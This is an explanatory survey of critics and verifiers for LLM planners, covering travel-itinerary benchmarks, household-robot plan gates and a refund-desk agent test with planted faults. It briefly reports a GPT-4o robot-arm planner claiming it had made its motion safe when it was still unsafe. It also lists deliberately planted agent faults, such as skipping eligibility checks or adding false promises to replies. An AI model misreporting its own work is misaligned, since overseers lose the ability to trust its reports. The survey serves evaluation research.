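*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) includes a real run on this request, without the three extra wishes. GPT-4o-mini booked a "Cozy Brooklyn Room" next to the Pratt Institute. The critics flagged that the booking broke the listing's minimum-nights rule and that a breakfast on day 3 was invalid or not in the data. They did not flag the room's location, although the Pratt Institute is in New York. The benchmark evidently assigns New York listings to other cities, so a critic that looks up the room in the benchmark's table will find it in Myrtle Beach.

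### What the critics added in 2024

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), from the same group at Arizona State University, was the first full test. It used TravelPlanner's own constraints as critics and allowed up to ten rounds for each of 180 requests. GPT-4-Turbo wrote fully correct itineraries for eight requests (4.4%) without the critics and 37 (20.6%) with them. The model's name may be wrong, because the paper's appendix lists an earlier version of GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from none to nine. It got two right with only the format critics, three with only the hard-constraint critics and five with only the commonsense critics.

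The follow-up paper, the one with the Brooklyn room, tested newer models and added three tasks from another benchmark, Natural Plan. In trip planning, the model must order three to ten European cities so that every hop has a direct flight and the traveller is in the right place for each event. Meeting planning means seeing as many friends as possible in a day, and calendar scheduling means finding a time when everyone is free. Each cell shows the share of problems solved without critics, then the share solved with up to ten rounds of criticism.

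| Task | Problems | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The largest gain was GPT-4o's rise from 3.43% to 40% in trip planning. Oddly, without critics, GPT-4o did worse than its own smaller version, which suggests that something other than planning ability held it back, perhaps the format of its answers. On the hardest problems, with ten cities to visit, it improved only from none right to six out of 200.

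For meeting planning, the only critic apart from the format check tests whether each meeting can happen. As described, it doesn't test whether the plan includes as many friends as possible, so it would accept a plan to see one friend when there was time for five.

### Why most itineraries still failed

In TravelPlanner, the critics and the grader apply the same constraints, so an itinerary that passes every critic is correct by the benchmark's definition. In the 79% of requests that GPT-4-Turbo failed, it used up its ten rounds without producing a plan that passed every critic.

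One reason is the number of checks. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that TravelPlanner's scoring code enforces eight commonsense constraints and five hard ones. With critics, GPT-4-Turbo's final itineraries satisfied 89.2% of the commonsense checks, but only 40.6% of the itineraries satisfied all eight. This is very close to the 40% expected if errors were independent ($0.892^8 \approx 0.40$). 39.4% of the itineraries met all their hard constraints, and 20.6% met all constraints of both kinds.

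The other reason is that the model did not revise well. If every request were equally hard, ten independent attempts with a 4.4% chance each would succeed 36% of the time, but the loop succeeded only 20.6% of the time. Requests differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the feedback was useless, and neither paper reports a control that generates ten fresh itineraries and uses the critics to choose one. Detailed feedback did help in calendar scheduling, where GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when the prompt said only that the time didn't work. Naming one clash worked about as well as naming them all, much as in Blocksworld. Asking for several proposals in every round helped more, raising the model's score from 61.6% to 87.4%.

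In a further experiment, Gundawar and colleagues deleted a room from all later prompts once a critic had rejected it, for example because it required a stay of seven nights and the traveller had only five. GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, apparently because the model had often wasted revision rounds on rooms that could never be acceptable. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved.

Qiu and colleagues went further by building rules into the planning process. Before the model chooses a restaurant, their code removes every one the traveller has already visited. With Claude Sonnet 4, this system got 35.6% of itineraries fully right, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a Google system of several cooperating agents. Both systems also had to search for their own data, so these scores are not comparable with those above. Even with the same rules given as text, ATLAS did worse on a sample of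 100 requests. But the new system broke more hard constraints than ATLAS (336 against 265), because its code mostly enforced the commonsense ones.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports 11 commonsense violations in 1,000 itineraries, but it also reports that only 54.4% of the itineraries passed every commonsense check. At that rate, more than 450 itineraries had at least one violation each.

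Solvers have since done far better than any of these systems. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites pass rates above 97% on TravelPlanner for symbolic methods, which use a solver to find an itinerary. The case for preferring critics to solvers has therefore not held up on this benchmark. Once developers have expressed every requirement precisely enough for code to check, a solver can often use the same requirements to find a plan.

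### All the checks at once

Newer models fail a smaller share of checks, but a plan still has to pass all of them. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and settings on 467 problems of more than 30 types, including travel, staff rotas and emergency response. Each problem has a checklist. The best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 92.35% of the checks, but only 63.17% of its plans were fully correct.

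If each check independently had a 92.35% chance of passing, a plan with six checks would pass them all 62% of the time, and a plan with 15 would do so 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 got 63.4% of plans with two to six checks right, and 40.0% of plans with 15 or more. Its errors therefore seem to cluster in the same plans, which leaves more plans free of errors than independence would predict.

The partial score can also make comparisons between systems misleading. GPT-5.4 passed 90.0% of checks at its medium setting and 84.6% at the next setting up, but the shares of fully correct plans were almost equal, at 58.1% and 58.6%. The share of fully correct plans matters more to a traveler, since one missing flight can spoil an itinerary with 14 good entries.

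Requiring every check to pass also magnifies the critic's errors. PlanningBench uses a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to judge its checklists. If such a judge wrongly failed 2% of the items a plan had satisfied, about 18% of perfect plans with ten-item checklists would count as failures. Some of the 37% of GPT-5.4's plans that the judge failed may therefore have been correct. Rule checkers have the same problem whenever one of their functions is too strict.

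In two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures, the main fault was a wrong calculation or assignment, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a clash in a schedule. Format errors made up only 3.4%. The format critics that GPT-3.5-Turbo often needed have become less important, but functions that add up prices and compare times would still have many errors to catch.

The 2024 scores are now a poor guide to what models can do without help. Zhao and colleagues report that an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters solves 21.0% of TravelPlanner's validation requests by itself, about as many as GPT-4-Turbo solved with ten rounds of criticism. After reinforcement learning on 300 PlanningBench problems, it solved 43.8%. Training on checked plans can evidently improve results on a new benchmark, although in the PDDL experiment of Belcamino and colleagues, the model solved nothing in unfamiliar domains. But PlanningBench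 includes travel problems, so TravelPlanner was a less unfamiliar test.

### Rules for feasibility, a judge for the rest

LLM-Modulo allows learned critics for soft constraints, but the TravelPlanner experiments did not use any. Gundawar and colleagues call the commonsense constraints "style critics", but checking whether a restaurant appears twice has little to do with style. TravelPlanner's constraints do not include a relaxed pace or a day that suits a grandparent.

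GroupTravelBench covers both kinds. An agent plans a trip for two to six people, played by language models, who reveal their wishes only in conversation and often disagree. Cheng and colleagues then grade the itinerary with nine rule checks:

- every journey between cities has a flight or train with a workable schedule
- every night away has exactly one hotel
- the times of each journey and activity are consistent
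- nobody is in two activities at once
- visits fall within opening hours
- there is local transport between activities
- each day's events are in chronological order
- every item has a cost that agrees with the data
- everyone taking part belongs to the group

An LLM judge rates five other qualities from 1 to 5: whether the agent invented facts, how sensibly it used its tools, how well it talked to the group, how fairly it handled conflicts, and how humane the plan is. A humane plan allows time for meals and rest, has variety, and considers the needs of children and older people. The judge is told to ignore format, arithmetic and anything else the rules cover. A second model reviews the judge's reasoning and can lower the score.

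| Agent | Plans that pass all nine checks | Judge's score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 12% | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 7% | 57.3 |

The judge gave its highest scores to an agent whose plans were invalid 92% of the time. Those scores may still have been right, because the judge rated only the conversation and the comfort of the trip, and Cheng and colleagues found that its scores agreed with human preferences on 100 sampled runs. But a developer who used such a score as the only check would accept mostly invalid plans.

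The low validity figures measure first drafts that no critic has reviewed, because the run ends once the agent submits an itinerary. A plan can also fail because a cost is missing from an otherwise workable day. The nine checks would be natural critics in a loop like LLM-Modulo, and using them this way might raise the figures considerably.

Cheng and colleagues also turned many matters of taste into rules. Each simulated traveller has a hidden table of things they must have, would prefer, would rather avoid or refuse. Code then awards two points for satisfying a "must", for instance, and deducts one for including something the traveller would rather avoid. A relaxed pace becomes limits on sights per day and active hours. These rules make the score repeatable, but they create sharp cutoffs, such as treating four sights as fine and five as too many.

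Real travellers don't supply such tables, so an agent has to find out what they want. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered 64% of the preferences by talking to the group, and no other agent recovered more than 31%. Even a well-coded critic would therefore miss at least a third of what people wanted if it worked from the agents' notes.

### Whether the rules are right

Few researchers report how often their checkers are wrong. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes a rule checker for Natural Plan's trip planning that extracts the constraints from the request and identifies which ones an itinerary satisfies. Two of the researchers compared the checker's results with their own assessment of 100 itineraries by GPT-4.1. The checker was exactly right on 95, and the other five had what the researchers call minor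 discrepancies, such as a misread constraint.

With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. The test also doesn't show how many of the five errors would have turned a rejection into an acceptance or the reverse.

In these requests, each flight day counts toward both the city the traveller leaves and the one where they arrive, so a checker that counted every day once would reject every correct answer. One request is for 18 days in six cities, with stays of 5, 2, 2, 5, 4 and 5 days. The stays add up to 23 days, but they fit into 18 because the five flight days are each counted twice.

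Comparing an itinerary with a stored answer is even stricter, and worse, because it can reject valid itineraries. Zhang and colleagues found many that met every constraint but did not match Natural Plan's single reference solution. Gundawar and colleagues found the same problem in calendar scheduling, where the benchmark accepted only one meeting time even when others were free, so they rewrote the grader to accept every valid time.

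Other evaluations do not test the rules themselves. *Iti-Validator* (Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem, 2025) checks the timing of international trips with four rules. Visits must not overlap, each stay must last at least two days, and each journey must take at least the minimum flight time and at most twice that. The flight times come from an online database, with four hours added for airports. On trips to four cities, the rules rejected 48% of itineraries from a Gemini 2.0 model, 97% from GPT-4o-mini and all of those from LLaMA2-7B.

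The models did not reliably fix their own itineraries, even when given a list of the faults and three attempts. The researchers therefore had the program adjust the arrival and departure times until all the rules were met, and they report that this corrected 100% of the invalid itineraries. This result shows that the program works as intended, but it doesn't test whether the rules are right, because the same rules were used to identify the invalid itineraries and to check the corrections.

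At least one of these functions is questionable. The prompt specifies the flight time plus one hour for airports, but the validator requires the flight time plus four. For a seven-hour flight, a model that followed the prompt exactly would allow eight hours, and the validator would reject anything under eleven. Some of the reported failures may therefore be due to this conflict rather than bad planning.

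The rules also do not check whether the trip stays within the dates in the prompt, so a correction that delays later stops could bring the traveller home after their holiday ends. They do not check whether flights exist either. When the researchers asked for specific flights, one model offered a direct flight from Surat in India to Doha, which they describe as nonexistent.

### Critics written by GPT-4-Turbo

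Writing a function for each requirement takes time, and Gundawar and colleagues tried having GPT-4-Turbo do it. They told the model what each critic should do, which tables and functions the critic could use, and how the itinerary would be laid out. The model wrote eight critics. Four covered the hard constraints of budget, room type, cuisine and transport. The other four checked for missing information, repeated restaurants, repeated attractions, and entries that did not appear in the data.

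The researchers compared this code with the benchmark's own and report that it usually needed only small repairs, mostly to syntax and calls to other functions, before it worked as well as the original. They give no count of errors, and later researchers have measured model-written checkers more strictly.

The model also had a lot of help. The prompt for the budget critic lists every kind of cost to include and reminds the model to account for the number of travellers, a detail a programmer might forget. The researchers also had existing code to compare with, so they could find the mistakes. A developer in a new domain would have neither a finished list of requirements nor a correct version to test against. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a language model, with light human supervision, could also suggest which critics TravelPlanner needed, but they do not say how many it missed.

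Even correct functions can give wrong results if they receive wrong facts. For the 180 validation requests, the benchmark supplies details such as the budget and number of travellers in separate fields. The test requests lack these fields, so the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo extract the details from the English text. If the model misread $1,400 as $14,000, the budget critic could add up the costs correctly and still approve a trip the traveller could not afford.

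## Household robots: checking actions before they are carried out

A household robot starts acting on its plan within moments and can't undo every error, so several research groups have added a check between the planner and the robot. (Customer-service agents use similar checks to enforce company policy.) *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), from the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, is one of the most closely measured of these robot systems. It combines a language model that writes plans with about 250 lines of Python that check them.

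### A checker of 250 lines

SAGE works in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, where a plan is a list of commands such as `Open fridge`. The checker steps through the plan and stops at the first unmet precondition, much as VAL does, but its rules are written directly in Python and need no PDDL. It keeps a state with five fields: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what it has opened, and what it has switched on. Each verb has its own rule, and these are the most common:

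| Action | What must hold first |
|---|---|
| `Pick` an object | the robot has found something and its hand is empty |
| `Place` at a location | the robot is holding something and has arrived at that location |
| `Open`, `Close`, `TurnOn` or `TurnOff` an object | the robot has found that object |
| `PutIn` a container | the container is open |

When an action breaks a rule, the checker returns a reason from a fixed list, such as `NoFindBeforePick` or `PlaceWrongLocation`, and a template turns the reason into a short message for the model. Unlike VAL, the checker cannot test whether a plan achieves the goal, because the task is stated only in an English sentence. It therefore accepts a plan that follows every rule but fetches the wrong object.

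Suppose the robot has to take a potato out of the fridge and put it on the counter. (The plan is invented, but the rules are SAGE's.) The model first splits the task into sub-goals, here fetching the potato and putting it down, and then writes steps for each. For the first sub-goal it writes `MoveTo fridge`, `Pick potato`. When the checker reaches `Pick potato`, the hand is empty but the robot has found nothing, so the checker rejects the action with `NoFindBeforePick`. The model then rewrites the steps for this sub-goal:

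| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| `MoveTo fridge` | at the fridge |
| `Find fridge` | at the fridge; fridge found |
| `Open fridge` | at the fridge; fridge found; fridge open |
| `Find potato` | at the fridge; potato found; fridge open |
| `Pick potato` | at the fridge; potato found; fridge open; holding potato |

The steps for the second sub-goal, `MoveTo counter` and `Place counter`, stay as they were.

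SAGE makes similar local repairs when an action fails during execution. The program replays the completed steps through its rules to work out the current state, and the model writes new steps to finish the failed sub-goal from there. This takes at most two model calls. Bui and colleagues tested it by causing one failure in every task. All the planners they compared recovered from every failure, but SAGE needed 1.18 model calls on average, while planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan needed 2.87 to 3.71.

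The paper opens with a picture of the gate stopping a robot that tries to pick up a potato before the fridge is open. The rules in the table would miss some plans of this kind. If the model writes `MoveTo fridge`, `Find potato`, `Pick potato`, then `Pick` passes with the fridge still shut, because the robot counts as having found something and its hand is empty. A less common rule may cover this case, but no field seems to record that the potato is in the fridge, so the checker has no obvious way to determine which door has to be open.

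### Which scores are independent

A checker's own rules can make it look good, because a plan that has passed them will naturally score well on them. Bui and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the share of steps with satisfied preconditions as a diagnostic only. They also ran SAGE on a benchmark with its own model of how actions change a home, *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), and had two people judge whether the robot had completed its tasks. The main results, with the source of each score, were:

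| Measure | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked, four models on 38 tasks | the gate | 206 |
| Steps with all preconditions met | the gate's rules | 95.8% for SAGE, about 86% for two planners without a gate |
| Steps the simulator accepts, one-prompt planner | AI2-THOR | up 10.7 points with the gate |
| Executability, 305 tasks | Embodied Agent Interface | up 3.7 points (3B model) and 3.6 (7B), down 1.5 (14B) |
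| Correctness, same 305 tasks | Embodied Agent Interface | unchanged |
| Tasks completed, 72 judged items | two people | 53% for SAGE, 40% for the one-prompt planner |

The gate blocked 206 actions. That count doesn't show how many of them the simulator would also have refused, so some may be false rejections.

The 10.7-point gain (0.107 on the paper's scale) is better evidence, because the simulator accepts or rejects steps independently of the gate's rules. That gain was for a planner that writes the whole plan from a single prompt. Three more structured planners gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant. The gate also triggers a repair whenever it blocks an action, so part of the benefit comes from giving the model another try.

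Failures due to violated preconditions fell from 4.5% with the one-prompt planner to 0.27% with SAGE. The gate is meant to prevent these failures, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because SAGE also divides tasks into sub-goals and retrieves solved examples from a memory that overlapped with the 38 test tasks.

The results on the outside benchmark compare SAGE with and without its checker, which better isolates the checker's effect. The checker reduced redundant steps for every model, by 2.7 to 7.4 points. It made more plans executable for the two smaller models but not for the 14B model, the largest tested there. Missing steps were the most common runtime error when the benchmark's creators tested language models in 2024, so the checker targets a real weakness, but one that matters less as models improve. Correctness stayed the same because none of the rules checks whether a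 plan achieves its goal.

Human ratings were necessary because the automatic goal checkers had failed. One checker, which was also rule-based, gave a score of only 8% to reference plans that the simulator had already verified, so its rules were evidently wrong. The two human raters did not know which planner had produced which result, although one rater was an author of the paper.

The gate's clearest advantage is its speed. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer suitable for a robot, it checked a plan in a median of 0.008 milliseconds, while the language model took several seconds to write one. However, the rest of SAGE uses about seven times as many tokens as the one-prompt planner.

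### What passes the gate and still fails

SAGE's plans satisfied the gate's rules in 95.8% of their steps, but the simulator accepted only 71%. At least 24% of all steps therefore met every precondition the checker knew about and failed anyway. (The one-prompt planner had 60% of its steps accepted.)

Much of the problem is that the planner names objects the robot cannot see. On a harder set of tasks, made by joining two or three simple ones, 53% of SAGE's steps named an object that was not in view, compared with 55% for a comparable planner without the gate. The gate therefore made almost no difference to this error. About 94% of SAGE's steps on these tasks had satisfied preconditions, so nearly half of all steps passed the rules while naming an object that was not in view.

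Bui and colleagues call these steps hallucinations, but some of them may be reasonable. A potato in a closed fridge is out of view, but a good plan still has to mention it. The gate cannot distinguish a hidden potato from one that doesn't exist. A check against the list of visible objects would catch invented objects but would also reject every plan to fetch something from a closed cupboard.

### Learning the rules from attempts

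Someone has to write new rules when the robot gets new actions. Bui and colleagues argue that this is a mechanical job because a robot's software already lists its actions and what each one changes. They also tested whether a program could learn the rules from experience.

The program needs records of many attempted actions, each with the state beforehand and whether the action worked. For each verb, it looks for a set of facts that must all hold for the action to succeed. Suppose that `Pick` always failed with a full hand but sometimes succeeded with an empty one, both with the lamp on and with it off. The program would keep the empty hand as a precondition and drop the lamp.

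This method recovered 14 of the 16 handwritten rules in AI2-THOR's standard rooms and 13 in computer-generated houses. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with different actions, the learned rules scored 0.89 on held-out data. The gate performed as well with the learned rules as with the handwritten ones, and deleting rules at random made it worse only gradually.

The result is a rule checker that people can read and correct, with rules that come from data. Núñez-Molina and colleagues achieved a similar result less directly, by extracting action rules from trained transformers. In *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), a language model compares its predictions with what happened and infers rules from the differences. The system then converts these rules into code that corrects later predictions.

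Learned rules can be too strict or too loose. If the lamp was on during every successful `Pick`, the program might keep that as a precondition, and the gate would reject good plans whenever the lamp is off. If the program drops a necessary precondition, the gate accepts bad plans. A cautious learner can avoid false acceptances by keeping every fact as a precondition until it sees the action succeed when that fact is false. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) proves that a learner can guarantee sound plans without knowing the preconditions or effects in advance. The number of recorded runs it needs grows in proportion to the potential size of the rule set. The guarantee assumes that the learner sees the full state and that actions have predictable results, but neither assumption holds for a robot in a kitchen.

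The learner can also use only the facts that its state records, and people chose SAGE's five fields. Without a field for the potato's location, it can't learn that the potato's container must be open, however many failed attempts it is given. The attempts must include failures, which are harmless in a simulator but may not be in a kitchen with knives and glasses.

### Rules proposed by a language model

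In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a language model reads records of finished runs and writes rules, which ordinary code then enforces. GPT-4.1 chooses the robot's actions one at a time, and o3-mini reviews the records to find actions that failed or wasted time.

The rules are in linear temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to state how a system must behave over time. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not": $G$ means that something holds at every moment from now on, $F$ that it holds eventually, $X$ that it holds at the next moment, and $U$ that one thing holds until another becomes true. Among LogicGuard's rules for the video game Minecraft is

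$$G(\text{has wooden pickaxe} \Rightarrow X(\neg\,\text{craft wooden pickaxe})).$$

One rule is that if the agent has a wooden pickaxe, its next action must not be to make another. A standard tool converts the formulas for such rules into a finite-state machine, which tracks the run and reports any action that would break a rule. The machine therefore enforces the rules exactly as written, although a language model wrote them.

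LogicGuard's rules can exclude wasteful actions as well as impossible ones. Making a second pickaxe, for example, is wasteful but violates no precondition, so a checker like SAGE's would allow it. Other rules come from the environment's error messages, such as the one returned when the robot tried to soak a rag with the tap off.

On 100 simulated household tasks from the Behavior benchmark, the planner completed 47 on its own and 72 with LogicGuard. Some of the improvement may come from repetition, because the critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds and there was no control in which the planner retried them without new rules. The Minecraft experiment, where the agent had to mine a diamond, measures the rules' effect more directly. The share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the average number of actions needed to get a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, though with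 only five runs per setting.

The model that writes the rules can write bad ones, and rules that are too strict can leave the robot with no permitted action. LogicGuard therefore deletes any rule that the planner has tried to break more than a set number of times. This frees a robot blocked by a mistaken rule, but it would also delete a correct rule if the planner tried to break it often enough. Gokhale and colleagues allow for fixed safety rules written by experts, but apart from one baseline, their experiments used only rules written by the model.

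The choice of recorded facts was again the main weakness. In the household tasks, a program generated the list of facts and treated every object separately. If the goal is to put one of four plates in each of four boxes, there are 24 correct arrangements, and the critic has to write a formula that permits all of them. A single fact such as "every box has a plate" would make the rule trivial. For Minecraft, the researchers chose the facts by hand and did not have this problem.

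A similar division of labour can screen a request before planning begins. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) argue that constraint checkers catch only what an engineer thought to check for. In their system, SafeGate, a language model looks for physical, psychological and other hazards arising from the command, the surroundings and the person the robot serves. Code then matches each hazard to a template written by people and applies fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, and defers to a person if a critical fact is missing or a hazard has no template. If someone asks the robot to take hot coffee to their daughter, for example, the missing fact might be her age.

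SafeGate can detect dangers that no engineer listed, but it authorizes a command unless a rule blocks it. If the model fails to detect a hazard, the code cannot check for it.

### The same rules inside and outside the prompt

Another option, which might be easier, is to put the rules in the planner's prompt and ask the model to follow them. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot arm, with rules about its motion. SAGE treats `Pick` as a single step, but an arm can knock over a glass while picking up the right object.

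RoboCritics has GPT-4o write a program for the arm and runs it in simulation. The run produces a detailed trace of joint angles, positions and distances, which five short functions examine:

- the collision critic measures the gap between the gripper and nearby objects
- the joint speed critic looks for parts of the arm that move too fast
- the space critic measures how much of the workspace the arm sweeps through
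- the pose critic looks for "spearing", where the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point
- the pinch-point critic looks for places where two parts of the arm come close enough to trap a hand

Each returns an error (0 points), a warning (1 point) or an OK (2 points), so a program can score up to 10.

In one condition, the prompt contained the rules and an instruction to revise any code that might break them. In the other, the functions checked each run and sent the results back. GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each of three tasks. With the rules in the prompt, the programs scored 5, 8 and 6 (average 6.3). With external checks, they scored 8, 8 and 7 (average 7.7).

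The model made 2.3 attempts on average when it judged its own work, and all five when the functions judged it. The functions' checks therefore gave it more chances to improve, but it stopped early without them because it wrongly judged its programs safe. For example, it would write that it had reduced the speed for safety when the program's motion was still unsafe. Whether an arm moves too fast depends on the path the motion software computes, which the model is not given. To apply the rule correctly from the prompt, the model would have had to work out the arm's geometry itself.

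Three tasks is a very small sample, and the functions that supplied the feedback also calculated the scores. A user study with 18 people has the same problem. Participants who could use the critics wrote programs that scored about 1.2 points higher on two tasks, with no significant difference on the third. The score did not measure whether the robot finished its job, and one participant complained that a fix left the robot stuck trying to avoid an object when it could have gone over it. Kim and colleagues did not have robotics experts confirm the critics' results.

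Neither condition solved the pinch points. The functions detected them reliably enough, but the model could use only a small set of commands and had few ways to change the arm's posture, so it could do little with the critic's advice.

### Judges in place of rules

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) call rule-based verification "brittle and domain-specific" and use language models as critics instead. One model, the judge, reads a goal and a list of household actions. It explains the purpose of each action, marks any that should be removed, and names any that are missing. A second model then edits the list, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds.

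The action lists came from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator. They were therefore traces of human behaviour, which the judges reviewed as if they were plans. The researchers labelled 1,408 actions by hand and compared four judges with a rule-based baseline on a single pass. Recall is the share of the faulty actions that a critic flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right:

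| Critic | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Rules | 22% | 71% |

The rules did very badly, but the paper never describes them, so the comparison is weak evidence about rule checkers in general. The task also suits judges. People had already carried out these actions, so most of them were presumably possible, and the faults were mainly needless or missing steps. For example, picking up a remote control while making dinner violates no precondition. Flagging it requires the information that remote controls have nothing to do with cooking, which is available to a language model but isn't in SAGE's 250 lines.

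Several rounds of editing raised the best results to "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", according to the abstract, but no single pair of models achieved both. The pair that found 90% of the faults had 80% precision, and the pairs with 100% precision found at most 68% of the faults. Gemini 2.5 in both roles came closest, with 89% recall and 99% precision.

The judges' mistakes often involved keeping track of things over time. They missed objects that someone had picked up long before needing them. In one list for setting a dinner table, a person put a plate on the table and then picked up another. Both appeared in the list only as "Plate", so the judge flagged the second pickup as a repetition. A program that gave each plate its own name would not have confused the two. Rules and judges could therefore complement each other, with code tracking the objects and a model deciding whether an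 action serves the goal. Neither this study nor SAGE's tested the combination.

### Facts the robot has not observed

A correct rule can still be useless if the robot doesn't know whether the rule's condition holds. The robot can't safely follow the usual convention of treating missing facts as false. When it has just entered a kitchen, it hasn't looked in the fridge, so "the potato is in the fridge" is missing from its state whether or not it is true. Guessing would save the time needed to look, but the guess could be wrong.

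Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, keeps observed facts and guesses in separate lists. A language model writes several candidate plans and notes what each one assumes, for instance that the potato is in the fridge or that it is in the cupboard. The system then settles the unknown facts one at a time:

1. A model estimates the probability $\mu$ that the fact is true, and how uncertain that estimate is.
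2. If $\mu$ is close to 0.5 or the uncertainty is high, the robot goes and looks. The answer joins the observed facts, along with anything else it saw.
3. Otherwise the system records a guess and looks no further.
4. In both cases, it drops the candidate plans that assumed the opposite.

At the end, a rule-based verifier examines the best remaining plan using only the observed facts and what follows from them. A guess can cause the system to discard a plan, but it can never help a plan pass. Suppose that the verifier is sound and the initial observations are right. If $Q$ is the set of facts the robot looked up, and $\varepsilon(p)$ is the chance that it misread fact $p$, then

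$$\Pr(\text{the accepted plan is feasible}) \ge 1 - \sum_{p\in Q}\varepsilon(p).$$

With five lookups that each have a 1% chance of error, an accepted plan is feasible at least 95% of the time, no matter how bad the guesses were.

A wrong guess can still eliminate the only plan that would have worked. The procedure as printed also has no later step to confirm guesses. A plan that depends on a guess therefore fails the final check, and planning has to start again, unless the robot happened to observe the guessed fact while looking for something else.

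The guarantee has a larger gap in practice, because the language model that writes each plan also lists the preconditions that the verifier checks. If the model omits the requirement that the microwave be open, the verifier won't check for it. SAGE avoids this problem by taking its preconditions from fixed rules for each verb.

On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the system succeeded 98.7% of the time, against 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, a difference of less than one task. Removing the verifier raised the failure rate from 2% to 9% and doubled the rounds of replanning from three to six. When the robot ignored uncertainty in deciding whether to look or guess, failures rose only to 4%, so the verifier mattered more than the policy for looking. The system needed several passes of learning from its failures to reach these figures. It succeeded only 88% of the time on the first pass and about 98% after three or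 four.

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) takes the opposite approach and judges plans by predicting what they would do. Given a camera image, GPT-4o proposes three plans for a small robot arm. A trained model predicts the scene's image features after each step, and a trained critic judges whether the predicted steps are coherent and whether the final scene meets the goal, a test that SAGE lacks. The critic can judge a request such as "put the red block to the left of the blue block" without a handwritten rule about left and right, but its training labels came from a rule that a simulator applied to the blocks' positions.

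In 60 trials on six tasks, the share of correct plans rose from 93.3% to 100% with the critic, and the arm succeeded in 50 trials instead of 32. Fixing incorrect plans can explain only a few of the 18 extra successes, because GPT-4o alone produced only four incorrect plans. Most of the other failures without the critic were slips in grasping or placing a block, which the critic doesn't control. The rest of the improvement may have come from plans that were easier to carry out, or from luck.

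Planning took 24 seconds per call with the critic and 3.4 seconds without it. The critic also depended on the quality of the predictions it judged. When the researchers substituted an older prediction model, the critic failed to approve 38% of the plans within the allowed number of revisions, and the robot carried them out anyway. These unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans the critic had approved.

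## Tool use and computer use: which errors rules and judges each miss

An agent that calls software tools or operates a computer leaves a trace that a critic can judge after the run. Measuring what the critic misses is harder, because it requires knowing where the errors are. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) therefore planted one known fault in each of 300 correct runs and gave the altered runs to a rule checker and several language models.

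### Faults planted at a refund desk

In each run, an agent handles a refund request at a simulated support desk. It has seven tools: find the customer, look up an order, read the refund policy for a product, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case to a person, and send a reply. A written procedure requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. The simulator does not enforce this procedure, so it will refund an order even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment system would. A run can therefore end with the right refund even though the agent broke the procedure, as also happens in customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench.

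A fixed script that always follows the procedure produced the correct runs. A second program introduced faults by changing one step of a run and replaying the altered calls, so every result still came from the simulator. The test set has 50 faults of each type and 100 correct runs.

| Fault | What the agent does | Right refund or escalation? | Reply changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | yes | no |
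| Invented argument | asks for the policy on a product that does not exist | yes | no |
| Skipped check | issues a refund without checking eligibility | in half the cases | no |
| Ignored result | refunds a different amount from the one authorised | no | no |
| Early stop | sends a holding message and stops | no | yes |
| Invented promise | adds a false sentence to the reply | yes | yes |

The rule checker goes through the trace once and keeps a pool of known values. The pool starts with the email address and order number in the request, and every successful call adds the values it returned. The checker reports a fault if the agent:

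1. passes a tool an argument that is not in the pool (free text is exempt)
2. checks the eligibility of an order it has not looked up
3. issues a refund without a passed eligibility check
4. refunds a different amount from the one authorised
5. refunds an order that belongs to someone other than the verified customer
6. refunds an order that already has a refund
7. sends no reply or several, or does something else after replying
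8. neither refunds nor escalates

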